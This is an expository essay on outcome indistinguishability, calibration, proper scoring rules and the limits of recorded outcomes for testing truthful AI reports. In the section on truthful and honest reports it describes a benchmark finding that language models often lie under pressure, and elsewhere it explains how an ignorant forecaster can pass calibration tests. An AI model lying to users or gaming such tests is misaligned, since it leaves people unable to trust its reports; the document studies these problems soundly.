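# Observable ground truth and the limits of test-based definitions of truthful AI reports

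## What does outcome indistinguishability test?

Outcome indistinguishability (OI) is a standard for judging algorithms that assign probabilities to events. An algorithm meets it when no test in a chosen class can distinguish the outcomes it predicts from those that occur. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea from cryptography and complexity theory, where a string of bits counts as random for practical purposes if no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a truly random one.

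The standard is of interest in AI safety because it gives one exact meaning to the demand that a system's reports deserve trust. But every test of this kind needs recorded outcomes to compare with the predictions, and people want AI systems to report on many things for which no such outcome exists.

### Predictors, Nature and distinguishers

Suppose a hospital's program puts a cancer patient's chance of surviving five years at 70%. The meaning of this number is not obvious, because the patient will either survive or die and nobody can repeat the five years. We could sort patients into a few types, say by age and tumour shape, and interpret 70% as the share of survivors among patients of the same type. As Dwork and colleagues point out, this interpretation fails once the program uses a patient's whole genome, since each patient is then the only one of their type.

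Another reading supposes that each patient has a true probability of survival, fixed by the unknown process that produces real outcomes, which the literature calls Nature. Nobody observes these probabilities. Nobody can tell from outcomes alone whether they lie strictly between 0 and 1 or are all exactly 0 or 1 because every patient's outcome is settled in advance. Oded Goldreich, in his comments on *Outcome Indistinguishability*, notes that neither the predictor nor the distinguisher has access to the true probabilities, since the same case is unlikely to occur twice.

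OI therefore tests outcomes instead. A predictor is a function that assigns each case $i$ a probability $\tilde p_i$ that some outcome will occur. A recorded outcome is one that has occurred and that someone has written down where a test can access it. The recorded outcome of case $i$ is $o_i^*$, which is 1 for survival and 0 for death. We can also use the predictor to simulate outcomes. For a patient with a prediction of 0.7, the simulated outcome $\tilde o_i$ is the result of tossing a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.7. A distinguisher is an algorithm that takes a case and an outcome, either recorded or simulated, and returns 1 or 0.

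Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, describe this as a comparison of two alternate worlds. Both contain the same kinds of patients. In the natural world the outcomes come from Nature, and in the simulated world they come from the predictor's coin tosses. Choose a class of distinguishers $\mathcal{A}$ and a small margin $\varepsilon$. The predictor satisfies OI for that class and margin when the following inequality holds for each distinguisher $A$ that the class contains:

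$$\left| \Pr_{(i,\,o_i^*)\sim \mathcal{D}^*}\big[A(i,o_i^*;\tilde p)=1\big] - \Pr_{(i,\,\tilde o_i)\sim \mathcal{D}(\tilde p)}\big[A(i,\tilde o_i;\tilde p)=1\big] \right| \le \varepsilon .$$

$\mathcal{D}^*$ is Nature's distribution over cases and outcomes, so the left-hand probability is the chance that $A$ returns 1 when given a random patient and that patient's real outcome. $\mathcal{D}(\tilde p)$ draws patients from the same population but samples their outcomes from the predictor's probabilities, and the right-hand probability is the chance that $A$ returns 1 when given a patient and a sampled outcome. The $\tilde p$ after the semicolon stands for whatever access $A$ has to the predictor. The absolute difference between the two probabilities is $A$'s advantage. OI requires every distinguisher in the class to have an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$.

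A distinguisher might return 1 for every patient over sixty who died. All that matters is whether it does so equally often in both worlds. Returning 1 does not signify approval, unlike passing a test in the older literature on weather forecasting, where a forecaster wants to pass as often as possible.

The strength of the standard depends on the class $\mathcal{A}$. If $\mathcal{A}$ contained a distinguisher for every conceivable subset of patients, only a predictor close to Nature's true probabilities could satisfy OI. Dwork and colleagues consider efficient distinguishers, and a predictor can satisfy OI against these without recovering Nature's probabilities. Suppose that half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, and that no efficient algorithm can guess which half a patient belongs to. A predictor that gives everyone a probability of 1/2 then satisfies OI.

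### Four levels of access

How much a distinguisher may see of the predictor makes a large difference. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a medical board that audits a program for estimating five-year survival under some course of treatment. The board receives patients' files, each with an outcome, and tries to tell whether the outcomes are real or simulated. It may have one of four levels of access:

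- No access: the board sees the files and outcomes but none of the program's predictions.
- Sample access: each file also shows the probability that the program gave to that patient.
- Oracle access: the board can query the program about any patient it likes, including patients outside the sample.
- Code access: the board can read the program's full implementation.

Queries give the board more power only if it can choose them after seeing a patient's file, as when it asks about similar patients. If it must finish its queries beforehand and keep only notes of a fixed length, a suitable class of sample-access distinguishers can distinguish just as well.

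More thorough audits also require more complicated predictors. If the distinguishers are Boolean circuits with $s$ logic gates and have no access or only sample access, a predictor with on the order of $s/\varepsilon^2$ gates can satisfy OI, however complicated Nature is. If each distinguisher can make $q$ queries, the bound rises to $s \cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$, and for the most general form of code access it grows doubly exponentially in $1/\varepsilon^2$. Some of this growth looks unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues prove that, if a well-studied problem of counting patterns in networks is as hard as it seems, there are simple query-making distinguishers that no comparably simple predictor can satisfy. They conclude that auditors of the risk scores courts use should at least be able to query the algorithm, since a list of its past predictions supports only weaker tests.

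### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

The lower two levels of access correspond to properties that statisticians can check group by group. The simplest related property is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, show that perfect calibration is a form of indistinguishability, because pairs of a prediction and a real outcome have exactly the same distribution as pairs of a prediction and a simulated outcome. Since nothing in such a pair identifies the case, calibration alone is a weak requirement, and a predictor that gives everyone the population average meets it perfectly.

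Multiaccuracy requires the average prediction to match the average outcome within every group of a given collection. Multicalibration also requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies within each group, so that among the members with a prediction of 0.3, about 30% have the outcome. Suppose every patient has an even chance of survival and a predictor assigns each of them 0 or 1 at random. In any large group defined by a simple rule, the average prediction will be close to the average outcome, so the predictor is multiaccurate, but it is not multicalibrated because only half of the patients with a prediction of 1 survive.

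Dwork and colleagues prove that OI with no access is equivalent to multiaccuracy, and OI with sample access to multicalibration, for closely matching classes of distinguishers and groups. For a group $S$, take the distinguisher that returns 1 when the case is in $S$ and the outcome is 1. Its advantage is the multiaccuracy error on $S$ multiplied by the share of the population in $S$. If the smallest group has share $\gamma$, OI with margin $\alpha\gamma$ therefore guarantees a multiaccuracy error of at most $\alpha$. Conversely, any distinguisher defines two groups, the cases on which it returns 1 when the outcome is 1 and the cases on which it returns 1 when the outcome is 0. A multiaccuracy error of at most $\varepsilon/2$ on such groups guarantees OI with margin $\varepsilon$. For multicalibration, the distinguisher also checks that the prediction has a particular value, which requires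 rounding the predictions to a finite grid and makes the constants somewhat worse.

In an invented example of the equivalence, a hospital has records of 1,000 patients. Of the 500 in group A, 400 survived, and of the 500 in group B, 100 survived. A program that predicts 0.5 for everyone is calibrated, since half of all the patients survived. The distinguisher "in A and survived" returns 1 on 400 of the 1,000 real records, or 40%. In the simulated world only half of group A survives, so it returns 1 on 250 of 1,000 records, or 25%. The distinguisher's advantage is 0.15, and the program fails for any margin smaller than that. Dividing 0.15 by group A's share of the population, one half, gives 0.3, which is the gap between the group's real survival rate of 0.8 and the prediction of 0.5.

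A program that predicts 0.8 for group A and 0.2 for group B passes. The distinguisher for group A returns 1 on 40% of records in both worlds, and the one for group B returns 1 on 10% in both. The constant prediction would also have passed if every distinguisher in the class had ignored the patient's group.

### How to build a predictor that passes

Dwork and colleagues also give an algorithm for constructing such predictors. It begins by predicting 1/2 for every case and then alternates between auditing and updating. In the audit, it estimates every distinguisher's advantage from recorded outcomes, this time keeping the sign: $\Delta$ is positive if the distinguisher returns 1 more often on real outcomes than on simulated ones. If no advantage is larger than $\varepsilon$, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it takes a distinguisher $A$ that exceeds the margin and changes each prediction to

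$$\tilde p_i + \frac{\Delta}{2}\big(A(i,1)-A(i,0)\big),$$

cutting off any result below 0 or above 1. The bracket picks out the cases on which the outcome makes a difference to $A$.

In the hospital example, the distinguisher "in A and survived" has $\Delta = 0.15$, and the bracket equals 1 for patients in group A and 0 for everyone else. The prediction for group A therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.575. At the next audit $\Delta$ is 0.1125, and the prediction rises to about 0.631. Each update closes a quarter of the remaining distance to 0.8. With a margin of 0.01, ten updates for group A and ten for group B bring the predictions to about 0.783 and 0.217. The algorithm then stops because $\Delta$ is within the margin for both groups.

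The proof that the algorithm always stops uses the mean squared distance between the predictions and Nature's true probabilities. Each update reduces this distance by at least $3\varepsilon^2/4$. The distance is at most 1 at the start, so there are at most $4/(3\varepsilon^2)$ updates. Nature's probabilities appear only in the proof. The algorithm uses only recorded outcomes, and it needs them for every audit.

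With fresh records for each audit, the number of records needed grows roughly as $\log|\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon^4$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of distinguishers. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, reduced this to about $\log|\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon^2$ for sample-access OI, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. At a margin of 0.01, that is roughly ten thousand times fewer records, ignoring constants and logarithms. For multicalibration, with a common measure of average error, their method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ records. It reaches this rate with deterministic predictors, which always give identical patients the same probability. Earlier methods reached it only with randomized predictors.

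*Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extended OI from yes-or-no outcomes to outcomes with many possible values or a continuous range. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extended it to data that arrive one item at a time, without assuming anything about how the data are generated. One of its examples is language modelling, where the predictor sees the text so far and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before the actual next token appears. With its method, the average gap between real and simulated tokens, as measured by a rich class of tests, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ tokens. Because the outcome here is the next token, a model that passes the tests has matched the text, whether or not the text is true.

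### Proper scoring rules

Forecasters more often grade probabilities with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives each prediction a score once the outcome is known. The most familiar is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $o$ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event's true probability is $q$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest only when $p=q$. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) classes the Brier score as strictly proper because forecasters who report anything other than their actual estimate can expect a worse score. In the hospital example, the constant prediction scores 0.25 on average, and the predictions of 0.8 and 0.2 score 0.16. We can't tell from the score alone how much of that 0.16 is due to chance and how much to a pattern the program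 has missed. Gopalan and Hu note this limitation for squared loss in general. Researchers now use the Brier score to grade language models on real-world events, as in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025). Like OI, it can only be applied when there is an outcome. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, scores only questions that have already resolved.

### Truthful and honest reports

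A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, but it scores their reports against what happened. A report is truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the words this way and defines both formally. Someone who sincerely reports a false belief is honest but not truthful, while someone who tries to lie but is wrong about the facts may tell the truth by accident.

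Some philosophers want honesty to cover more than a match between statement and belief. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) conclude that an honest act is one that gives the other person good reason for trust. They discuss a woman whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex that week. She answers that the ex has been ill for two weeks, which is true, although she had a date with him the night before. She has said only what she believes and has still misled her boyfriend. Much of the technical literature keeps to the narrower sense, which is enough to distinguish honesty from truth.

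In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked language models about 1,500 propositions with known answers, both in neutral terms and under pressure to lie. They treated a model's consistent neutral answers as its belief. They measured accuracy by comparing the belief with the known answer, and honesty by comparing the statement made under pressure with the belief. Across 27 models, all from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). These results are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a test of factual accuracy cannot replace a test of honesty.

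Measuring honesty requires some access to what the system believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that honesty has no operational definition where researchers lack that access. OI avoids this difficulty because it tests only truth. Even a distinguisher with code access gains its advantage from a difference between real and simulated outcomes, and a belief that doesn't affect the predictions doesn't affect the result. OI also tests truth only across many predictions. One patient's survival would not show that a predicted survival probability of 0.2 was wrong, but 400 survivors among 500 patients with that prediction would.

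### From a claim to a record

Calibration, scoring rules and OI all depend on the same chain. There must be a claim, such as a probability that a patient will survive five years. Some event has to settle the claim, and here it is the patient's survival or death within that time. Someone must then record the event where the test can read it, and finally the test compares the record with the claim. In the hospital example every link is in place for all 1,000 patients. Four kinds of claim break the chain, some of them wholly and others only in part:

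- counterfactual claims, about what would have happened had something been different, such as the claim that a patient who had surgery would have died without it;
- reports of hidden facts, or latent variables, which the party asking the question does not observe;
- long-horizon forecasts, whose dates lie years or decades ahead;
- statements by an AI system about itself, such as an account of why it gave a particular answer.

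## What does passing the test show when every outcome is recorded?

Even when every outcome is recorded, passing the test does not prove that a predictor's probabilities are right. A predictor can satisfy OI while giving every patient a badly wrong probability. In a related setting, where forecasts and outcomes alternate daily, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass any test that the true probabilities would pass.

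### An incorrect model that passes

In the earlier example, half the patients are certain to survive, and no efficient algorithm can tell which half. Nature's probabilities are all 0 or 1, so a program that predicts 1/2 for everyone is off by 1/2 on every patient.

To see why it still passes, suppose that some efficient distinguisher had an advantage of 0.1 against it. We could use the distinguisher to guess who survives. We run it on a patient's file twice, once with each possible outcome. If it returns 1 only for survival, we guess survival. If it returns 1 only for death, we guess death. Otherwise we toss a coin. These guesses would be right either 60% or 40% of the time, and if it were 40%, we would reverse them. Either way we would have an efficient algorithm that beats chance, and we assumed that no such algorithm exists. Giving the distinguisher more access to the program does not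 help, because the program's code contains only the number 1/2.

A distinguisher with unlimited computing power could easily expose the program by returning 1 whenever the outcome matched the patient's true half. It would return 1 on every real record but on only half of the simulated ones, an advantage of 1/2. In *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) state more generally that when the class contains every possible distinguisher, the largest advantage equals the average distance between the predictions and the true probabilities. A smaller class cannot give a larger advantage.

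Dwork and colleagues conclude that one can learn a model that is incorrect in ways efficient inspection cannot detect. The usual theory of pseudorandomness replaces a random object with a simple deterministic one, whereas their approach replaces a Nature that may follow complicated deterministic laws with a simple random model. They consider it futile to try to recover those laws from observations alone.

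How much the error matters depends on the use of the predictions. An administrator who needs to know how many patients will survive loses nothing by using the constant 1/2, but a patient wants to know whether they will survive. Closeness to the true probabilities is also not always the best measure. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a self-driving car must recognise obstructions on the road, and a model with a larger average error may be safer if its mistakes concern leaves rather than parked vehicles. A suitable class of distinguishers can single out the mistakes that matter.

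### Comparing predictions with Nature's probabilities

A stricter standard, which Dwork and colleagues call prediction indistinguishability, would compare the predictions with Nature's probabilities directly. The outcome is now real in both worlds, and only the probability shown beside it differs. In one world the distinguisher receives $(i, o_i^*, p_i^*)$, where $p_i^*$ is Nature's probability for case $i$, and in the other it receives $(i, o_i^*, \tilde p_i)$.

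A simple distinguisher makes this standard hard to meet. It returns 0 with probability $|o-p|$, the gap between the outcome and the probability shown, and otherwise returns 1. In the example above, it always returns 1 when shown Nature's probabilities, because each matches the outcome exactly, but only half the time when shown the constant 1/2. The program that passed every efficient OI test therefore fails this one by 1/2.

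More generally, suppose that Nature's probabilities are within $\tau$ of 0 or 1 on average. Dwork and colleagues prove that any predictor that holds this distinguisher's advantage to $\varepsilon$ must be within $4\tau+\varepsilon$ of Nature's probabilities on average. The condition on Nature is necessary for this particular distinguisher. If every true probability were 1/2, it would return 1 half the time whatever the predictions were. We can remove the condition by replacing $|o-p|$ with the Brier score $(o-p)^2$. From the formula for the expected Brier score, the distinguisher's advantage is then

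$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde p_i-p_i^*)^2\big],$$

the mean squared distance between the predictions and Nature's probabilities. For these distinguishers, passing and being close to Nature are the same thing.

In general, nobody can meet this standard. If a separate coin toss had assigned 0 or 1 to each patient, a predictor could get close only by having already seen nearly every patient's outcome. Nobody can run the test either, because it needs samples that include $p_i^*$, which no record contains.

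### Richer descriptions of each case

A pass also depends on how much the files contain about each case. A file may identify a patient uniquely and still lack the information that determines the outcome. Dwork and colleagues point out that a genome uniquely identifies almost anyone except an identical twin, but does not determine whether that person will repay a loan.

In the hospital example, the program that predicts 0.8 for group A and 0.2 for group B passed when the files listed only the patient's group. Suppose a new blood test finds a marker in 250 of the 500 patients in group A, and that 240 of the patients with the marker survived, compared with 160 of those without it. The distinguisher "in A, has the marker and survived" returns 1 on 24% of real records and 20% of simulated ones. This difference exceeds the margin of 0.01, so the program now fails, although neither its predictions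 nor the outcomes have changed.

The hospital can add the marker to the files and resume the earlier algorithm from the existing predictions, which then move towards 0.96 for patients with the marker and 0.64 for those without. The earlier bound on the number of updates covers all such additions together, however many the hospital makes. New information can therefore reveal errors in the predictor only a limited number of times, but passing the test doesn't show whether it will do so again.

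### Calibration without knowledge of the weather

Statisticians and economists have studied a similar question about weather forecasters. Each day a forecaster announces a probability of rain and then sees whether it rains. The forecaster knows how the test works and may want to pass it despite knowing nothing about the weather.

The statistician Philip Dawid proposed in 1982 that forecasts should at least be calibrated, and proved that forecasts based on the true probabilities eventually are. But forecasters can easily achieve calibration in other ways. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give the example of weather that alternates between dry and rainy days. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated, and so is one who predicts every day correctly. A forecaster who says 10% on dry days and 90% on rainy days is not calibrated, even though these forecasts are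 much more informative than always saying 50%.

In 1998 Foster and Vohra published a stronger result, showing that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of weather. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, their paper took seven years to get from technical report to publication, and several journals rejected it because they thought the result could not be true.

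Hart's own proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and an opponent, the rainmaker, who decides each day whether it rains. The forecaster tries to keep the calibration error low. After $T$ days it is

$$K_T=\sum_{d}\frac{n(d)}{T}\,\big|\bar a(d)-d\big|,$$

where $n(d)$ is the number of days with forecast $d$ and $\bar a(d)$ is the share of those days on which it rained.

Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may involve chance. The forecaster can then work out the probability of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%. A forecast of 70% means the real probability was between 65% and 75%. Over enough such days, chance should move the observed frequency by no more than another 5 percentage points, so it should rain on 60% to 80% of them. The calibration error is then at most 10%.

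So far the forecaster has a good reply to each strategy but needs to know which one the rainmaker is using. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, removes this need. In a game with finitely many strategies where players may randomise, if one player can secure a result against every strategy of the other when told it in advance, then that player has a single randomised strategy that secures the same result against all of them. This does not follow from logic alone, since every child has a mother but no one is the mother of all children. It holds here because the numbers of days and possible forecasts are finite and the forecaster may randomise.

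If the forecaster chooses from $N$ evenly spaced forecasts, $N^3$ days are enough to guarantee an expected error of at most $1/N$, so 1,000 days are enough for 10%. The proof shows only that a suitable strategy exists, but other authors have constructed explicit ones. The forecaster must randomise, because a rainmaker who could predict the next forecast could make it rain whenever that forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. The error would then never fall below one half.

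More detailed calibration tests do not solve the problem. A test could also require calibration on even days, on days after rain, and on every other selection of days that a computer program could make from past outcomes. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that an ignorant forecaster can meet all these requirements at once. Dwork and colleagues regard such requirements as the counterpart of multicalibration for endless sequences of forecasts.

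### Sandroni's theorem

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result beyond calibration to any test that passes or fails a forecaster after a fixed number of days. The only assumption is that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, whatever those probabilities are. Someone with no knowledge of the weather can then also pass with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on every possible sequence of outcomes.

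The proof again uses a game, which the forecaster wins by passing. Suppose the opponent picks one of several weather processes at random, and the forecaster knows the probability of each but not which one was picked. A random choice among processes is itself a process, with a definite probability of rain after each history. The forecaster can announce these probabilities, and they pass because they are true. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy of the opponent. Fan's minimax theorem, which covers games with infinitely many strategies, then implies that a single strategy works against all of them. The theorem requires a continuity condition, which holds because the test ends after finitely many days.

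Keeping the test secret does not get around this, as Foster and Vohra explain, because a forecaster who faces an unknown choice among such tests can treat the mixture as one more test that the true probabilities would pass. Passing or failing forecasters by a proper scoring rule does not help either. To set the pass mark, the tester would have to know what score the true probabilities would earn, and that depends on the unknown process. Scoring rules are still useful for comparing two forecasters.

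Letting the test run forever does not help much either. In *Many inspections are manipulable*, Shmaya (2008) proved the same kind of result for every test of day-by-day forecasts that is a Borel function, which is a mild mathematical condition.

### Ways around the theorem

Each way around Sandroni's theorem drops one of its assumptions. Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, require a complete theory in advance, with a probability for every possible history, including those that never occur. Their test assigns each theory a set of sequences, and the theory passes if the actual sequence is in its set. The set has probability 1 if the theory is true but is small in a topological sense. For a coin with a fixed bias, it could be the set of sequences in which the long-run share of heads equals the bias. They proved that there is a test of this kind that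 every randomised strategy fails on uncountably many sequences, but the proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute.

*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs such a test without that assumption. The construction starts from a list of sequences chosen so that every finite history is the beginning of at least one of them. Each listed sequence has a neighbourhood, made up of the other sequences that agree with it for long enough that the theory under test gives the neighbourhood very little probability. The allowed probability halves from each listed sequence to the next, so the total is also tiny. The test repeats this with smaller and smaller totals and rejects a theory only if the actual sequence lands in a neighbourhood every time. A true theory therefore passes with probability 1. But the neighbourhoods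 of every theory surround the same listed sequences, so however someone picks theories at random, there are sequences on which practically all of them fail.

This guarantees only that an ignorant expert can fail. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that failure is likely, or that a theory that passes must resemble the true process. For any finite list of possible processes, an ignorant expert can still pass with high probability under each of them. The test also relies on forecasts for histories that did not occur. Olszewski and Sandroni distinguish it from prequential tests, which an ignorant expert can still pass. Prequential tests use only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way.

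Another approach limits the forecaster's computing power. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) describe a test that runs in time proportional to the length of the sequence, but that an ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing only by solving very hard problems. The sequence of outcomes spells out a large number followed by a list of its possible factors. The test fails anyone who did not give a high probability to a correct factorisation when one appears. To pass without knowing the process, the forecaster would have to factor large numbers, a problem whose difficulty much of today's encryption depends on. *Can theories be tested*, by Chung, Lui and Pass, shows that this defence has limits by proving an incompleteness theorem for computationally limited testing when Nature is itself an efficient algorithm.

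A second expert can also help. Feinberg and Stewart proposed a test in 2008 that requires each forecaster to be calibrated given what the others said. On the alternating weather, the forecaster who always says 50% fails if a rival predicts every day correctly, because it always rains when the rival says it will. But this only helps if at least one of the experts knows the truth. Foster and Vohra cite a result of Olszewski and Sandroni that, if none does, they can all independently produce false forecasts and still pass.

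The tester may also know something about the process. If the only possibilities were coins of different biases, the long-run share of heads would identify the right one. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) allows a much wider range of theories, those in which a forecaster can learn from data and eventually has little left to learn. The expert must name a date by which they can make sharp predictions about future frequencies. Someone who knows the process passes, and nobody can pass reliably without knowing it. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) shows that a test that cannot be gamed also exists when the order of outcomes carries no information.

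### Tests and distinguishers

All these results concern tests that forecasters want to pass and that the true probabilities nearly always pass. A distinguisher need not have either property. Dwork and colleagues describe one that estimates the outcome rates in two groups from several records and returns 0 with a probability equal to the difference between them. With survival rates of 0.8 and 0.2, it returns 1 only 40% of the time on real data, so it would be useless as a pass-or-fail test because it would usually reject the truth. But a predictor that gave both groups the same survival rate would fail OI, because the distinguisher would return 1 almost always on outcomes simulated from its predictions.

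If the truth must pass a test whatever the true probabilities are, the test can check whether the outcomes look like draws from the stated probabilities, but its result can hardly depend on what those probabilities are. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for tests of this kind, OI with sample access and prediction indistinguishability are equivalent up to a factor of three in the margin. Giving such a test Nature's own probabilities would hardly make it stronger. The result doesn't cover the distinguisher based on $|o-p|$, because that distinguisher always returns 1 when Nature's probabilities are all 0 or 1, but only half the time when they are all 1/2.

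### What carries over to outcome indistinguishability

The basic form of OI assumes that cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution and that the predictor is finished before it is audited on fresh records. Sandroni's argument fails here because cases drawn from a randomly chosen distribution of this kind are generally not independent. Suppose the opponent tosses a coin once to decide whether every patient survives or every patient dies. A daily forecaster can say 50% for the first patient, observe the outcome and be right about all the others, but a predictor fixed in advance cannot adapt this way. If its average predicted chance of survival is $m$, a distinguisher that returns 1 whenever the patient survived has an advantage of $1-m$ when everyone survives and $m$ when everyone dies, and at least one of these is 1/2 or more.

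No one can therefore be sure of passing the basic form of OI without information about the population. The construction algorithm gets this information from recorded outcomes. When the hospital's program predicts 0.8 for one group and 0.2 for the other and passes the test on fresh records, it has captured a real difference between the groups, even if each patient's outcome depends on something no efficient algorithm can find.

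The proof that simple query-making distinguishers can require very complicated predictors uses an idea close to Fortnow and Vohra's. The outcomes encode answers to a series of increasingly hard problems, and a distinguisher checks the answer to a hard problem by querying the predictor about easier ones.

When cases arrive one at a time and the predictor can respond to each outcome, passing also requires no prior knowledge. Farina and Perdomo's method for sequential data satisfies OI whatever process produces the data, just as Foster and Vohra's forecaster is calibrated for any sequence of weather. Foster and Vohra describe calibration as a guarantee that forecasts will agree with outcomes when we look back, but it does not ensure that the next forecast is any good. When the distribution is fixed, passing on enough fresh records also supports predictions about new patients, but only for the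 patterns that the distinguishers check and only while the population stays the same.

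## Why can recorded outcomes not check a claim about something unrecorded?

So far, every prediction has concerned a recorded outcome. The test fails for claims about anything else because a fact that doesn't affect a distinguisher's input cannot affect its output. This is a simpler problem than limited computing power or a forecaster who games the test.

### Two worlds with the same records

Let $X$ be the case, $O$ the recorded outcome and $Z$ a fact that nobody records. A system reads $X$ and issues a report $R=r(X)$ about $Z$. Now take two possible worlds, $P$ and $Q$. Pairs of a case and a recorded outcome have exactly the same distribution in both, but $Z$ differs. For any distinguisher $A$,

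$$\begin{aligned}\Pr_P[A(X,O,R)=1]&=\sum_{x,o}P(x,o)\,\Pr[A(x,o,r(x))=1]\\&=\sum_{x,o}Q(x,o)\,\Pr[A(x,o,r(x))=1]=\Pr_Q[A(X,O,R)=1].\end{aligned}$$

The second line replaces $P(x,o)$ with $Q(x,o)$ because the two are equal. The calculation does not involve $Z$, so $A$ returns 1 equally often in both worlds. $A$ also returns 1 equally often on the simulated outcomes in OI, because they depend only on the cases and the predictor. $A$ therefore has the same advantage in both worlds, so the predictor passes in both or fails in both. If the report about $Z$ is true in $P$ and false in $Q$, we cannot use the test to tell which world we are in.

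The argument holds however much computing power the distinguisher has, and even if it can read the system's code. More records do not help, because a thousand independent draws from $P$ have the same distribution as a thousand from $Q$. In the earlier example of patients whose survival was settled in advance, a powerful enough distinguisher could expose the program that predicted 1/2 for everyone, but no distinguisher can tell $P$ from $Q$.

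A system's report can also depend directly on $Z$ if the system saw something that was never recorded, such as a camera feed that nobody stored. We then count the report as part of the record and compare worlds that agree on $X$, $O$ and $R$. Suppose the system reports a fault in 30% of machines. Those machines have the fault in one world, while in another the system is responding to a harmless vibration in them and the faults are in other machines. The test data are the same in both worlds. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge starts from this possibility.

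A quantity is identified if the full distribution of the recorded data determines its value. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) describes an identification problem as one in which even unlimited observations, combined with the analyst's assumptions, do not reveal what the analyst wants to know. Often the data rule out only some values. A test can then reject a report that gives one of those values, but it can't determine which of the remaining values is correct. A claim about $Z$ is therefore testable only as far as the recorded data and the tester's assumptions identify $Z$. This follows from the definition of a distinguisher and needs no evidence about any particular AI system.

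### Positive scans without biopsies

Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 people for a disease and 300 of the scans are positive. Nobody has a biopsy. In world $P$, all 300 people with positive scans have the disease, while in world $Q$ only 150 do. A program reports that 50% of people with positive scans have the disease. The report is calibrated in $Q$ and far too low in $P$.

A distinguisher that returns 1 for positive scans does so 30% of the time in both worlds. One that returns 1 only for positive scans from women over sixty also does so equally often in both, and every other test on the scans gives the same results in both too. A million more scans would not help tell $P$ from $Q$, but twenty biopsies of randomly chosen people with positive scans would. In $P$ all twenty would find the disease, whereas in $Q$ this would happen about once in a million attempts. Similarly, the blood marker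 in the previous section could expose an error because the hospital had added it to the files.

We could do without the biopsies if we knew how accurate the scanner was. Suppose it gives a positive result for 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people. If a share $d$ of those scanned are ill, then $0.9d+0.1(1-d)=0.3$, so $d=0.25$, and 75% of the people with positive scans are ill. The report of 50% would be wrong. But a scanner that gives a positive result for 60% of ill people and 20% of healthy people would also produce 30% positive scans if a quarter of the people were ill, and then 50% of those with positive scans would be ill, as reported. The scan results fit both scanners, so whether the report is right depends on what we assume about the scanner.

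Zheng, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, consider it impossible in general to give a valid range for an unobserved quantity without some such extra structure. Their method requires a known model of how the hidden quantity produces outcomes. One of their examples is wildfire risk, which nobody observes directly; a dangerous place may go a whole season without a fire. From past weather and fire counts, the method first constructs a range that contains a new count with a probability of, say, 99%. It then calculates how likely each possible risk level is to produce a count outside that range. For the true level, this probability is at most 1% on average, so it can reach 10% in no more than one case in ten. The method discards every level that reaches 10%, so it keeps the true level at least 90% of the time. If several levels predict the same counts, the method keeps or discards them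 together.

### Outcomes that depend on a decision

Many records include only some outcomes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave a name to cases in which a human decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. For example, if a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court later learns whether the defendant returns for their hearing, but if the judge jails the defendant, nobody learns whether they would have returned.

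D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, met the same problem when advising a company that made small loans. When loan officers approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, repayment data showed who was right. When they refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment to record.

A model trained on such data learns only about the cases that people selected. In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), it estimates $P(Y\mid X,D=1)$ instead of $P(Y=1\mid X)$, where $Y$ is the outcome and $D=1$ marks a selected case. An OI test on the same data covers only released defendants, so a predictor can pass it and still be badly wrong about the defendants in jail.

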